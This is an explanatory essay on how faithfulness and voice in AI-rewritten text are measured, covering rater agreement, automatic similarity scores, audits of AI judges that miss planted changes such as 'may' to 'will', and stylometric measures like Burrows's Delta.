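Agreement on voice is far lower. When Li and colleagues asked which rewrite sounded more like the same person, alpha was 0.103 and AC1 was 0.303. The researchers prefer AC1 because raters favoured their system at a similar rate on nearly every item, which lowers alpha. That is a fair point, but 0.303 is also low. If two raters ignored the texts and each picked the same system at random 70% of the time, they would agree in 58% of cases, with a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.28. The comparison is rough because the real study had a third option, but it suggests that AC1 could be about 0.3 even if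 raters' choices depended very little on the individual posts.

In Tan and colleagues' review, two reviewers rated the same 90 rewrites. Their agreement, measured by kappa weighted to count larger gaps between ratings more heavily, was as follows.

| What the reviewers rated | Average, out of 5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fidelity | 4.13 | 0.336 |
| Fit to the context | 4.36 | 0.164 |
| Naturalness | 4.41 | 0.128 |
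| Fit to the invented person | 4.32 | 0.044 |
| Fit to the local style | 4.35 | −0.097 |

These reviewers co-wrote the study, so they presumably understood the criteria better than people recruited through a website would. Both thought the rewrites were good overall, but they agreed no more than chance would predict on which ones had better voice or style. This may be partly because the scores were bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to measure agreement on. But factual fidelity also had a high average score, and its kappa was clearly better.

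It would be a mistake to read the gap between 0.768 and 0.103 as the difference between content and voice. Pauli and colleagues deliberately made half of their rewrites wrong, often blatantly, and used raters who had done good work for them before. Li and colleagues showed people pairs of rewrites that could be very similar. AuthorMix offers a fairer comparison, because the same people judged the same rewrites on everything:

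| Question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning (three options) | 51% | 0.32 |
| Fluency (two options) | 70% | 0.19 |
| Style (two options) | 56% | 0.11 |

Meaning still comes out ahead of style, but by much less, and 0.32 is a long way below what Krippendorff recommended. People agree well about content when the mistakes are obvious. With ordinary rewrites, where the question is often whether an embellishment matters, they agree only modestly. (Fluency has the highest raw agreement but a low alpha because most of the rewrites were fluent, as in the mostly good batch above.)

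Such a study can still be useful when agreement is low. If there are enough judgments and 70% of them favour one system, the preference is probably real even when nobody can predict which posts a given rater will choose, because averaging over many people removes much of the noise. But low agreement means that one person's verdict on one rewrite can't be trusted, and that is the verdict an individual author would want. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for polished prose.

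### When one rating affects another

Raters usually score style, content and fluency separately, as if the three were independent. Pauli and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely the average scores correlated in five earlier sets of ratings.

| Task | Style and content | Style and fluency | Fluency and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences, by computer | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
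| Simplifying sentences, by people | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Changing how formal a text is | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Making inappropriate arguments appropriate | 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Making a positive review negative, or the reverse | −0.34 | not rated | not rated |

They suggest two explanations. Some systems tend to be better than others at everything, so the content and style scores rise and fall together. But a large change of style can also damage the content, and then the style score rises as the content score falls.

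The reviews are the clearest case of this conflict. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a request to make a sentence negative turns "The screen is just the right size" into "The screen is too small". Any rewrite that met this request would have to change the reviewer's opinion of the screen. Raters judging whether the content was preserved therefore have to decide how much of it the request covered. Pauli and colleagues dealt with this by telling raters to judge only the content unrelated to the requested change.

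The scores may also be correlated because raters don't keep the questions separate. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for cases where a good impression in one respect raises the scores in others. For example, a smooth sentence may feel more accurate than a clumsy one. The correlations can't show how much of the pattern comes from the rewrites and how much from the raters, because either would produce the same numbers.

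This is a serious worry for AI rewriting because current models are best at fluency. If fluency raises the scores for meaning, raters will be most generous to the rewrites whose distortions are hardest to notice. One remedy is to have different people rate meaning and fluency. Another is to plant errors in fluent rewrites and count how many the raters catch, which shows how far to trust their other ratings.

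### What studies used to leave out

For years, human ratings of content and style preservation were hard to judge because researchers said little about how they collected them. Briakou and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on changing the style of a text, 69 of which used human raters. In 45% of these evaluations, it was unclear who the raters were. Only 20% of the papers reported agreement between raters, and only four released the ratings. The papers used ten different names for keeping the meaning, including "content retainment" and "semantic adequacy". Five-point scales were the most common, but others ran from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 10.

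The review ended with a list of what researchers should report: how they recruited and paid the raters, how many people judged each text, how well the raters agreed, how the texts were chosen, and the exact questions. Two years later, *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar list to 68 human evaluations and found 67 inadequately described. Many of the papers it covered were older than the review's list, so we can't infer much about whether anyone had followed that list.

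The best recent studies are much better. Thillainathan and colleagues report their questions, pay, recruitment rules and agreement figures. They also calculated in advance that 34 sentences would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and they used 50.

Some recent papers still describe their rating studies only briefly. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a small Microsoft model, reports that human raters generally accepted reordered sentences and synonyms but strongly penalised small shifts in the facts or in what the author implied. Most authors would want the line drawn in roughly the same place. However, the paper covers the rating study in a single paragraph and doesn't give the number of raters or any measure of how well they agreed. The researchers then used the ratings to calibrate an AI judge, a language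 model that scores rewrites, so readers can't check the human standard behind its scores.

### Testing what readers understood

A rating scale records people's opinions about whether the rewrite kept the meaning. A comprehension test measures this more directly. People read the rewrite and answer questions about its content, and the researchers mark the answers against the source text.

Sweta Agrawal and Marine Carpuat used a reading comprehension test in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2024) to evaluate texts simplified by people and by nine computer systems. Readers could mark a question as unanswerable. Even for the best system trained on examples of simplification, at least 14% of the questions seemed unanswerable from the simplified text. A rater using a five-point scale might have given many of those texts a 4, but the comprehension test shows which information is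 missing.

A rewrite can also be easier to understand than the original. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a Google language model. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions, and 14.6 points higher when the texts were biomedical. Preservation ratings can't measure this improvement because their top score is "same as the original".

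The method would suit the rota message well. Before seeing any rewrite, the employee could write a few questions and the answers a reader ought to give. For example, the employee could ask whether the rota will leave people short (certainly, possibly or not stated) and what they would be short of. Marking readers' replies against the employee's answers, as well as against the replies of people who read the source text, would make it possible to tell a distortion from an improvement.

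Good questions take work to write, and a test covers only what its writers thought to ask. A question about certainty may also prompt readers to look for a "may" they would otherwise have missed. The method is little use for measuring voice, because a reader can answer every question about the rota correctly without being able to tell who wrote the message.

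## Automatic scores of content preservation

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers with thousands of rewrites to check usually have a program score them. The five main scoring methods are word overlap, embedding similarity, two-way entailment, question answering, and asking another language model.

Two edits of the rota message show how these differ. The source text was:

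> I think the new rota may leave some of us short, and nobody asked us.

One edit changes a single word, which turns a possibility into a prediction:

> I think the new rota will leave some of us short, and nobody asked us.

The other changes much of the wording but keeps the meaning, or as near as makes no difference:

> I think some of us could end up short under the new rota, and no one asked us.

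A good score of content preservation would put the rephrasing above the edit with "will".

### How each score works

BLEU, the best-known word-overlap score, comes from machine translation, where researchers use it to compare a computer's translation with a human one. To score a rewrite against its source text, a program calculates the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the source, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the rewrite is shorter than the source. The edit with "will" keeps 14 of 15 words, 12 of 14 pairs, 10 of 13 triples and 8 of 12 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of 0.80 out of 1. The rephrasing shares no run of four words with the source, so its BLEU is zero. The heavy edit ("The new schedule will leave staff short, and employees were not consulted") also gets zero.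 BLEU therefore wrongly ranks the edit with "will" above the harmless rephrasing, and it can't separate the rephrasing from the heavy edit, which changed almost everything.

Embedding similarity depends less on exact words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers (384 for MiniLM, a small model popular with researchers). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

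A simplified model shows why changing "may" to "will" hardly lowers this score. In this model, each word has its own arrow, the arrows of different words are all at right angles, and a sentence's arrow is the sum of its words' arrows. The edit with "will" has a cosine of 0.94 with the source text, because all the other words are the same, while the rephrasing has a cosine of only 0.76. Real models give the rephrasing a higher score, since their developers train them to place paraphrases close together. But they also tend to give "may" and "will" similar arrows, because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence, so the harmful swap may lower the score even less than in the simplified model. In a text of several hundred words, the swap would barely change the score.

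*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a real example of two long sentences about grants that differ only in whether extra funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, but it rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them.

According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of similarity in this field depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. But the models tested in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) captured the effect of negation to some extent, since adding one produced relatively large angles between sentence embeddings.

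Two-way entailment turns the strictest criterion of intent, that each text must entail the other, into a score. Developers train a model on pairs of sentences that people have labelled by whether one follows from the other. An evaluator uses this model to estimate the probability that the source entails the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite entails the source, then keeps the lower figure. The edit with "will" should fail because the source doesn't entail it: a rota that may leave people short won't necessarily do so. The edit should still entail the source, since someone who thinks the rota will cause a shortage presumably also thinks it may. Failure in this direction alone indicates that the rewrite added to the claim, while failure only in the other direction would indicate that it lost something. The rephrasing should pass both ways. This assumes that the model handles words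 like "may" correctly, and a single probability for a whole page doesn't show which sentence went wrong.

A question-answering score automates the comprehension test. In QuestEval, for example, one model writes questions, another answers them from the source text and from the rewrite, and a program compares the answers. The answer to "What could leave some of us short?" is "the new rota" in all three versions of the message. Only a question about certainty would distinguish "may" from "will", but question-writing programs tend to generate questions about people, things and amounts.

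An AI judge receives both texts and instructions for comparing them. Pauli and colleagues told their judge which change of style the author had requested and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the rewrite kept the meaning. Because the prompt includes the request, the judge can allow for changes the author asked for. The other four methods, in their usual form, can't do this. If the employee had asked for a firmer message, two-way entailment would still count "will" as a failure. But a judge's standard depends on the prompt and the model, and nobody can recalculate its score by hand, as they could a BLEU score.

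### Which scores agree with people

Pauli and colleagues compared how closely eight scores correlated with human ratings of content preservation. They first used existing collections of rated rewrites for tasks such as simplifying sentences and making them more formal, and then 500 rewrites of their own, half of them with planted errors.

| Score | What it compares | Existing rewrites by computer systems | New test set |
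|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of words | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | Words, including synonyms | 0.56 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| BERTScore | Each word's embedding with its closest match | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | Both texts, using a model trained on human ratings | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Cosine | Embeddings of whole sentences | 0.62 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| QuestEval | Answers to questions | 0.41 | 0.21 |
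| AI judge (Llama 3) | Both texts and the request | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| The researchers' own score | Both texts and the request | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On the existing rewrites, BERTScore comes first and an AI judge seems to offer nothing extra. On the new test set, the judge is far ahead and cosine similarity is worthless. (The existing collections also included some rewrites written by people. There the judge led with 0.59, followed by cosine with 0.46.)

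Pauli and colleagues think the conclusion reverses because of the rewrites in the older data. Systems that did well tended to stay close to the source text, and systems that did badly tended to stray from it, so any measure of closeness to the source also seemed to measure whether the meaning was preserved. In the new test set, the faithful rewrites are the ones that moved furthest from the original wording. In the part where the task was to make a headline more positive or negative, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.82, meaning that rewrites with lower BLEU scores tended to get higher human ratings.

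The researchers deliberately made the test hard for cosine similarity by pairing closeness with errors, so the correlation of 0.01 doesn't estimate how the score performs on ordinary rewrites. But it does show that the earlier correlation of 0.62 wasn't a fixed property of the score. Someone who uses cosine similarity on a new batch of rewrites can't tell which correlation to expect without having people read some of them, which is the work the score was supposed to save.

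The judge's result also calls for caution. The paper describes the judge as a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but its appendix lists a version with 8 billion, so it is unclear which size produced the 0.82. Small changes to the prompt made little difference on the new test set, where the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83, but on an older collection of customer reviews they lowered it from 0.36 to as little as 0.17. Many of the planted errors were also blatant, so a judge that catches them may still miss subtler changes, such as "may" becoming "will".

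Two-way entailment was not among the eight scores, so the comparison can't show whether it would have kept up with the judge.

### A score that takes the request into account

The researchers' own score is based on how language models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers can therefore measure how surprising each token of an existing rewrite is.

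A token in a rewrite is probably a change of content if it is unlikely as part of the requested style change, as ordinary paraphrase, and as repetition of the source text. The model receives the source text and the rewrite up to that token under three different instructions: to rewrite the sentence in the requested style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. Each instruction yields a probability for the next token, and the score keeps the highest of the three because one likely explanation is enough.

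The next step is to take the logarithm, which makes improbable tokens count heavily. The logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.5 is about −0.7, and that of 0.01 is about −4.6. Finally, the score averages over all *n* tokens, so that long rewrites don't score worse just for being long:

C = (1/n) × the sum over all tokens of log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

Invented probabilities show how this would work on the rota message. Suppose the employee asks for a more formal version, each word is one token, and every word copied from the source has a probability of 0.9 under the instruction to repeat. An exact copy then scores −0.11. Changing "rota" to "schedule", which has a probability of 0.3 under the instruction to be formal, lowers the score to −0.18. Changing only "may" to "will", which has a probability of at most 0.03 under any instruction, lowers it to −0.33. The harmful change lowers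 the score about three times as much as the requested one, although each replaces a single word.

This only works if the model gives "will" a low probability. If "will" also had a probability of 0.3, the two edits would get the same score. That could easily happen, because language models often change hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *From 'May' to 'Is'* and found that they altered how certain a claim sounded in 30% to 49% of rewrites, depending on the model. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The formula measures whether a change is typical of a language model, so it will probably give the smallest penalties to the distortions that language models make most often.

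On the new test set, the score came second to the AI judge. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.57 using a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.47 using one with 3 billion. On the positive and negative headlines, neither version correlated significantly with human ratings.

### Why similarity has no agreed threshold

An evaluator who uses a similarity score to approve or reject rewrites needs a threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states the standard rule, which is to accept a text if its cosine similarity with the original is at least some threshold. It also lists changes that the rule should reject even though they barely alter the wording, such as swapping the subject and object or moving a negation. If such a change scores higher than a harmless rephrasing, as "will" did in the simplified model, any threshold low enough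 to accept the rephrasing also accepts the distortion.

In practice, researchers tend to report a high average and conclude that the rewrites kept the content. What they call high varies:

| Study | Embedding model | Cosine between rewrite and source text | Cosine between unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen | MiniLM | 0.84 to 0.90 (averages for three AI models) | 0.22 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | MiniLM | 0.90 to 0.95 (averages for 23 AI models) | 0.11 |
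| Sourati and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | above 0.95 for 87% of pairs | no comparison group |

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three models rewrite personal stories and took the averages in the table as confirmation that the rewriting mainly changed style and left the content alone. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, drew a similar conclusion from their much higher figures, for a range of texts from Reddit stories to political speeches. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), passed this on as a sign that the models had "largely maintained the original meaning".

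The two sets of figures come from different embedding models, so we can't conclude that the rewrites in one study were more faithful than those in the other. Some models produce arrows that all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get a high cosine. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) illustrates the problem with an imaginary model in which the average cosine between two random words is 0.99, so a cosine of 0.95 would mean that two words were unusually different. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

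van Nuenen did measure random pairs. Sourati and colleagues argue that their study needs no control group because each original text serves as the baseline for its own rewrites. That would be fine for showing that one kind of prompt changes texts more than another, but it doesn't help anyone interpret 0.95.

A baseline of unrelated texts isn't enough either, because it shows only that the rewrite is still about the same subject. A rewrite can have a high cosine similarity to the original and still lose important details. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers and counted how many of the original numbers reappeared. Every model's average cosine was about 0.90 or above, yet the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, left out a quarter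 of the numbers on average. That average counts abstracts with no numbers as perfect. Among abstracts that had numbers, the average loss was over a third. Two people who read a sample of the rewrites also found invented procedures and missing hedges, including a "weakly" that had qualified a reported increase.

Some of this loss comes from the method. The models had to reduce each abstract to bullet points and then expand those into a new abstract, which tends to lose details and is not how most people polish a text. The count was also strict, so "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counted as missing. But whatever the reason for the loss, the cosine similarity stayed high and so did not detect it.

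Abdulhai and colleagues used the same MiniLM model as van Nuenen and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They plotted the embeddings of student essays before and after revision. When students revised their own essays, the points moved a little, in various directions. When AI models revised the same essays, the points moved much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had changed what the essays meant.

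The two results are compatible as measurements. If all the arrows have length 1, the distance between their tips is the square root of 2 − 2 × cosine. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to a distance of 0.57, and van Nuenen's average of 0.22 for random pairs corresponds to 1.25. A rewrite with a cosine of 0.84 has therefore moved about 45% as far from its source text as an unrelated story would be, and one with a cosine of 0.90 has moved 36% as far. The same movement can look larger when reported as a distance than as a cosine.

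The disagreement is about what the movement means, and a cosine alone can't support either conclusion. To show that 0.84 means the content survived, van Nuenen would need to know how the same model scores similar stories whose meaning has been deliberately changed. A score of 0.84 would be reassuring if stories with a reversed conclusion or a missing "not" scored 0.5, but not if they scored 0.97, as the example about grants suggests they might. Sourati and colleagues would need the same test and a baseline for unrelated texts.

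Abdulhai and colleagues have a better baseline, because they can compare the AI's revisions with the students' own. But they would need to show that the shared direction reflects meaning. Embeddings also respond to style, so if all the AI models made the essays more formal, the points would move together even if every argument survived. Careful human editors could test this by making the same essays more formal without changing the arguments, to see whether the points move in that direction too. The plot also reduces 384 dimensions to the two along which the essays vary most, so a common movement may look more dominant than it is. However, the researchers' case that AI revision changes meaning doesn't depend on the plot alone, because the grammar edit that reversed a student's comparison changed the meaning regardless of its cosine similarity.

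### What AI judges approve

AI judges did best in Pauli and colleagues' comparison, but most of the errors there were easy to see. On 24 and 25 November 2026, Kaliutau ran a harder test of whether a judge that detects a small change of commitment when it is the only change will still detect it when the surrounding text has also changed.

Kaliutau took 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words from a public collection of AI-written texts and planted one change in each. Forty changes affected possibility or necessity, such as "may" to "will". Another 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly" to "exactly". Each judge saw the changed passage under three conditions:

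1. The planted change was the only difference from the source text.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, had also reworded the rest of the passage, but had kept the sentence with the planted change word for word.
3. The passage was the same as in the second condition, but the prompt included a checklist. It told the judge to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject a rewrite that changed any of them "even if the overall topic and gist match".

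By Kaliutau's criterion, the judges should have rejected the passage in every condition. A false approval was a verdict that the rewrite preserved the meaning despite a known change. To check that the judges weren't answering blindly, each prompt also included a copy of the source text with only a heading added, which they should approve, and a flat denial of the source text, which they should reject.

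| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Because the same sentence appears in every condition, Kaliutau could compare verdicts passage by passage. Rewording the rest of the passage raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. Adding the checklist lowered them by 76.0, 54.5, 34.2 and 24.0 points, respectively. No verdict changed in the opposite direction in any of these comparisons.

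Failing to detect the change is only part of the explanation. In one passage, the planted change turned "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" into "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the rest of the passage had changed too, DeepSeek approved it and explained that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not affect the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same text because of that word. DeepSeek detected the change each time but judged it by different standards.

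This makes sense if "preserves the meaning" is as ambiguous for an AI judge as it is for a human rater. A judge has only one change to assess when a passage differs from its source by a single word, but when nearly every sentence differs, it may assess only whether the gist is the same, and a change from "often" to "always" might pass by that standard. With the basic prompt, the judge only had to say whether each passage preserved the meaning of the source, so some of the false approvals could be seen as reasonable answers to a vague question. But people who use AI judges to check rewrites often ask this kind of question, and an author who chose "often" deliberately would not want a change to "always" approved.

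### How far the audit can be trusted

The size of the effects makes chance an unlikely explanation, and all eight comparisons were highly significant. But only both of Qwen's comparisons and Gemma's comparison with the checklist met the criteria Kaliutau had set in advance. The other five had too many passages without a usable verdict in both conditions, because a judge had run out of space or returned an answer in the wrong format. Still, every difference would keep its direction even if all the missing verdicts had gone the other way.

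A more serious problem is that the rewording introduced changes of its own. An assistant who didn't know the verdicts reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. This makes the false approvals look worse, because the judges had more reasons to reject those passages and still approved many of them. But it also makes the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge with a checklist might reject a passage for one of the other changes without detecting the planted one. In at least one reviewed passage, the rewording instead weakened the planted change by adding an exception to "always" in the next sentence.

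Gemma, one of the four judges, did all the rewording. It approved more of the altered passages than any other judge. This may not reflect a bias toward its own prose, because Gemma was also the most lenient when the planted change was the only change, and it had written none of those passages. The four judges were small models or versions built for speed, so stronger models may do better. One person chose the changes to be clear-cut, so the percentages don't estimate how often a judge would miss changes in everyday editing.

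The audit's biggest gap is that it never tested whether the checklist makes judges reject good rewrites. The only passages that deserved approval were copies of the source text with a heading added, which are much easier to approve than a thorough but faithful rephrasing. A judge that rejected everything except near-copies would therefore have a perfect record in the table's last column. GLM approved 74 of 78 of these copies without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, which is a small warning sign. The other three judges approved all of them with the checklist.

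### Where AI judges do well

Evidence on faithful rephrasings comes from a different field, the grading of reports on computer failures. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) used two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade such reports against reference reports of about 2,400 words. To check that the judges weren't just rewarding familiar wording, the researchers had another model write two new versions of each of the 90 references, one that kept the meaning but changed the wording as much as possible, and one that changed the substance but kept as much of the wording as possible.

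The judges gave the faithful versions an average of 0.99 out of 1 and the altered versions 0.17. Word overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, was lower for the faithful versions (0.56) than for the altered ones (0.87). The overlaps for the two edits of the rota message happen to be close to these figures, at 0.55 for the harmless rephrasing and 0.87 for the edit with "will".

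So AI judges can accept a thorough rewording and reject a change of substance, at least when the change is large. The altered reports differed in what had happened and why, whereas each of Kaliutau's passages had one planted change of a word or so. The judges in *SLS-BENCH* were also stronger models and used a detailed rubric with seven criteria. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The researchers checked only ten of each kind of version by hand.

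The same judges were less accurate on finer distinctions. In a separate test, the researchers made reports progressively worse and asked each judge to assign one of five grades. GPT-5.2 chose the right grade 90% of the time and Sonnet 62%. GPT-5.2 sometimes penalised harmless additions, and rewording the rubric didn't fix this. Sonnet penalised additions less but missed more real faults.

Belem and colleagues took a narrower approach that suits small changes of commitment better. They asked an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two texts expressed the main finding with greater certainty, rather than whether a rewrite preserved the meaning. The judge had to list the signs of certainty in each text before answering, and wasn't told which text was the original. Because AI judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders. If it chose a different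 text each time, they counted the pair as a tie.

They compared the judge with 129 people, who rated 240 pairs between them. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater, so the judge was a better guide to general opinion than one person chosen at random. Doing better than one person is easier than it sounds, because the raters agreed with each other only weakly, with an alpha of about 0.25. When people disagree this much about which of two sentences sounds more certain, no judge can match all of them, and an author writing for one particular reader may learn little from the average.

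A judge's usefulness depends on how often it approves distorted rewrites, how often it rejects good ones, and how common distortions are. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 rewrites contain a distortion, and that a judge approves all 700 good ones. If it also approves 78% of the distorted ones, as DeepSeek did without the checklist, a quarter of the 934 approved rewrites are distorted, which is only slightly below the 30% before judging. At DeepSeek's rate with the checklist, only about four distorted rewrites would get through. But if the checklist also led the judge to reject half of the good rewrites, authors would lose 350 usable texts, and many would probably switch the check off. To find out whether the checklist has this effect, someone would have to extend an audit like Kaliutau's with thorough rephrasings that careful readers accept as faithful, and count how many the judges reject.

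## How voice is measured

A rewrite can keep every claim and hedge and still not sound like the author. Raters often disagree about whether it does, so researchers also use software to measure features of voice. Some count features such as contractions and pronouns. Others compare how often two texts use the most common words, or train a model to recognise texts by the same author.

### Counting features of style

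The employee's message about the rota ("I think the new rota may leave some of us short, and nobody asked us") has three first-person pronouns and an average word length of 3.5 letters. The heavy edit ("The new schedule will leave staff short, and employees were not consulted") removes all three pronouns and raises the average to 5.1 letters. Researchers call features such as pronoun use and word length stylometric markers. They pay particular attention to function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers choose them largely out of habit and need them whatever the topic.

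Van Nuenen measured such markers in the same study that reported high cosine similarities for personal stories. The 300 stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts. One prompt asked the model to "improve" the story while preserving its meaning, another only to "rewrite" it, and the third to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers, chosen beforehand from earlier research on style.

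The table shows the average change across the three models when the prompt asked only for an improvement.

| Marker | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Vocabulary richness, from words used only once (Honoré's R) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Vocabulary variety, from how soon words repeat (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
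| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Repetition of vocabulary (Yule's K) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |

Every marker moved in the same direction in all three models, whether the prompt used "improve" or "rewrite". In one story, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying".

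The agreement between models from three companies on 13 markers is striking, but it doesn't amount to 13 separate findings because some of the markers are related. A text with less repetition will usually score higher on both measures of vocabulary and lower on Yule's K, and replacing short common words with longer ones changes several other markers at once. Choosing the markers beforehand prevented van Nuenen from keeping only the ones that happened to agree. But a different list might have included habits that the models don't change, so the results can't show how much of an author's style survives overall.

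Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect size, ignoring direction, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to the usual threshold for a large effect.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

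Even without the request, GPT-5.4 changed the markers less than the other two models did with it, so an author's choice of model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. But GPT-5.4 looks worse on another of van Nuenen's measures, how predictable each text was to GPT-2, an old language model. GPT-5.4's rewrites had become more predictable than the other models' had. A model can barely change most markers and still replace an author's unusual phrases with more predictable ones.

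Asking the models to preserve voice reduced the increase in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. It also led GPT-5.4 and Claude to overcorrect, so their rewrites used contractions slightly more often than the originals and had shorter sentences.

In one case, asking Claude to preserve the narrator's voice seems to have backfired. The narrator had noticed that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and wrote "I became worried". Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and added a passage about an almost instinctive need to see people doing okay.

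van Nuenen also counted signs of how narrators placed themselves in their stories. The improved versions had more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and fewer words such as "because" and "therefore". The narrators sounded more as if they had already made sense of what happened to them. Asking for voice preservation reduced these two effects by only 33% and 17%.

### Burrows's Delta

Markers show how a text has changed, but an author may also want to know whether the rewrite still resembles the rest of their writing. Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002 to help identify who wrote disputed texts, measures how much two texts differ in their use of common words.

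A program first lists the most common words in a collection of texts by several authors. Burrows originally used 150 words, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), while *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the most common range. For each word, the program takes its frequency in a text, subtracts the average frequency in the collection, and divides by the standard deviation. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text is above or below average. Delta is the average difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring which is higher:

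Δ = (1/n) × the sum over all *n* words of |z₁ − z₂|

(Some researchers, including those behind *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023), add the differences up without averaging them, which doesn't change which author comes out closest.)

The figures in this example are invented and cover only three words. Suppose someone compares a large batch of the employee's AI-rewritten emails with unassisted emails by the employee and by a colleague. Frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

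| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Employee | Rewrites | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50 | 10 | 42 (−0.8) | 56 (+0.6) | 60 (+1.0) |
| "I" | 30 | 12 | 48 (+1.5) | 36 (+0.5) | 24 (−0.5) |
| "but" | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 5 (0) | 4 (−0.5) |

The distance between the rewrites and the employee's own emails is (1.4 + 1.0 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1.3. The distance to the colleague's emails is (0.4 + 1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.63. Under Delta, the colleague would therefore be the more likely author of the rewrites.

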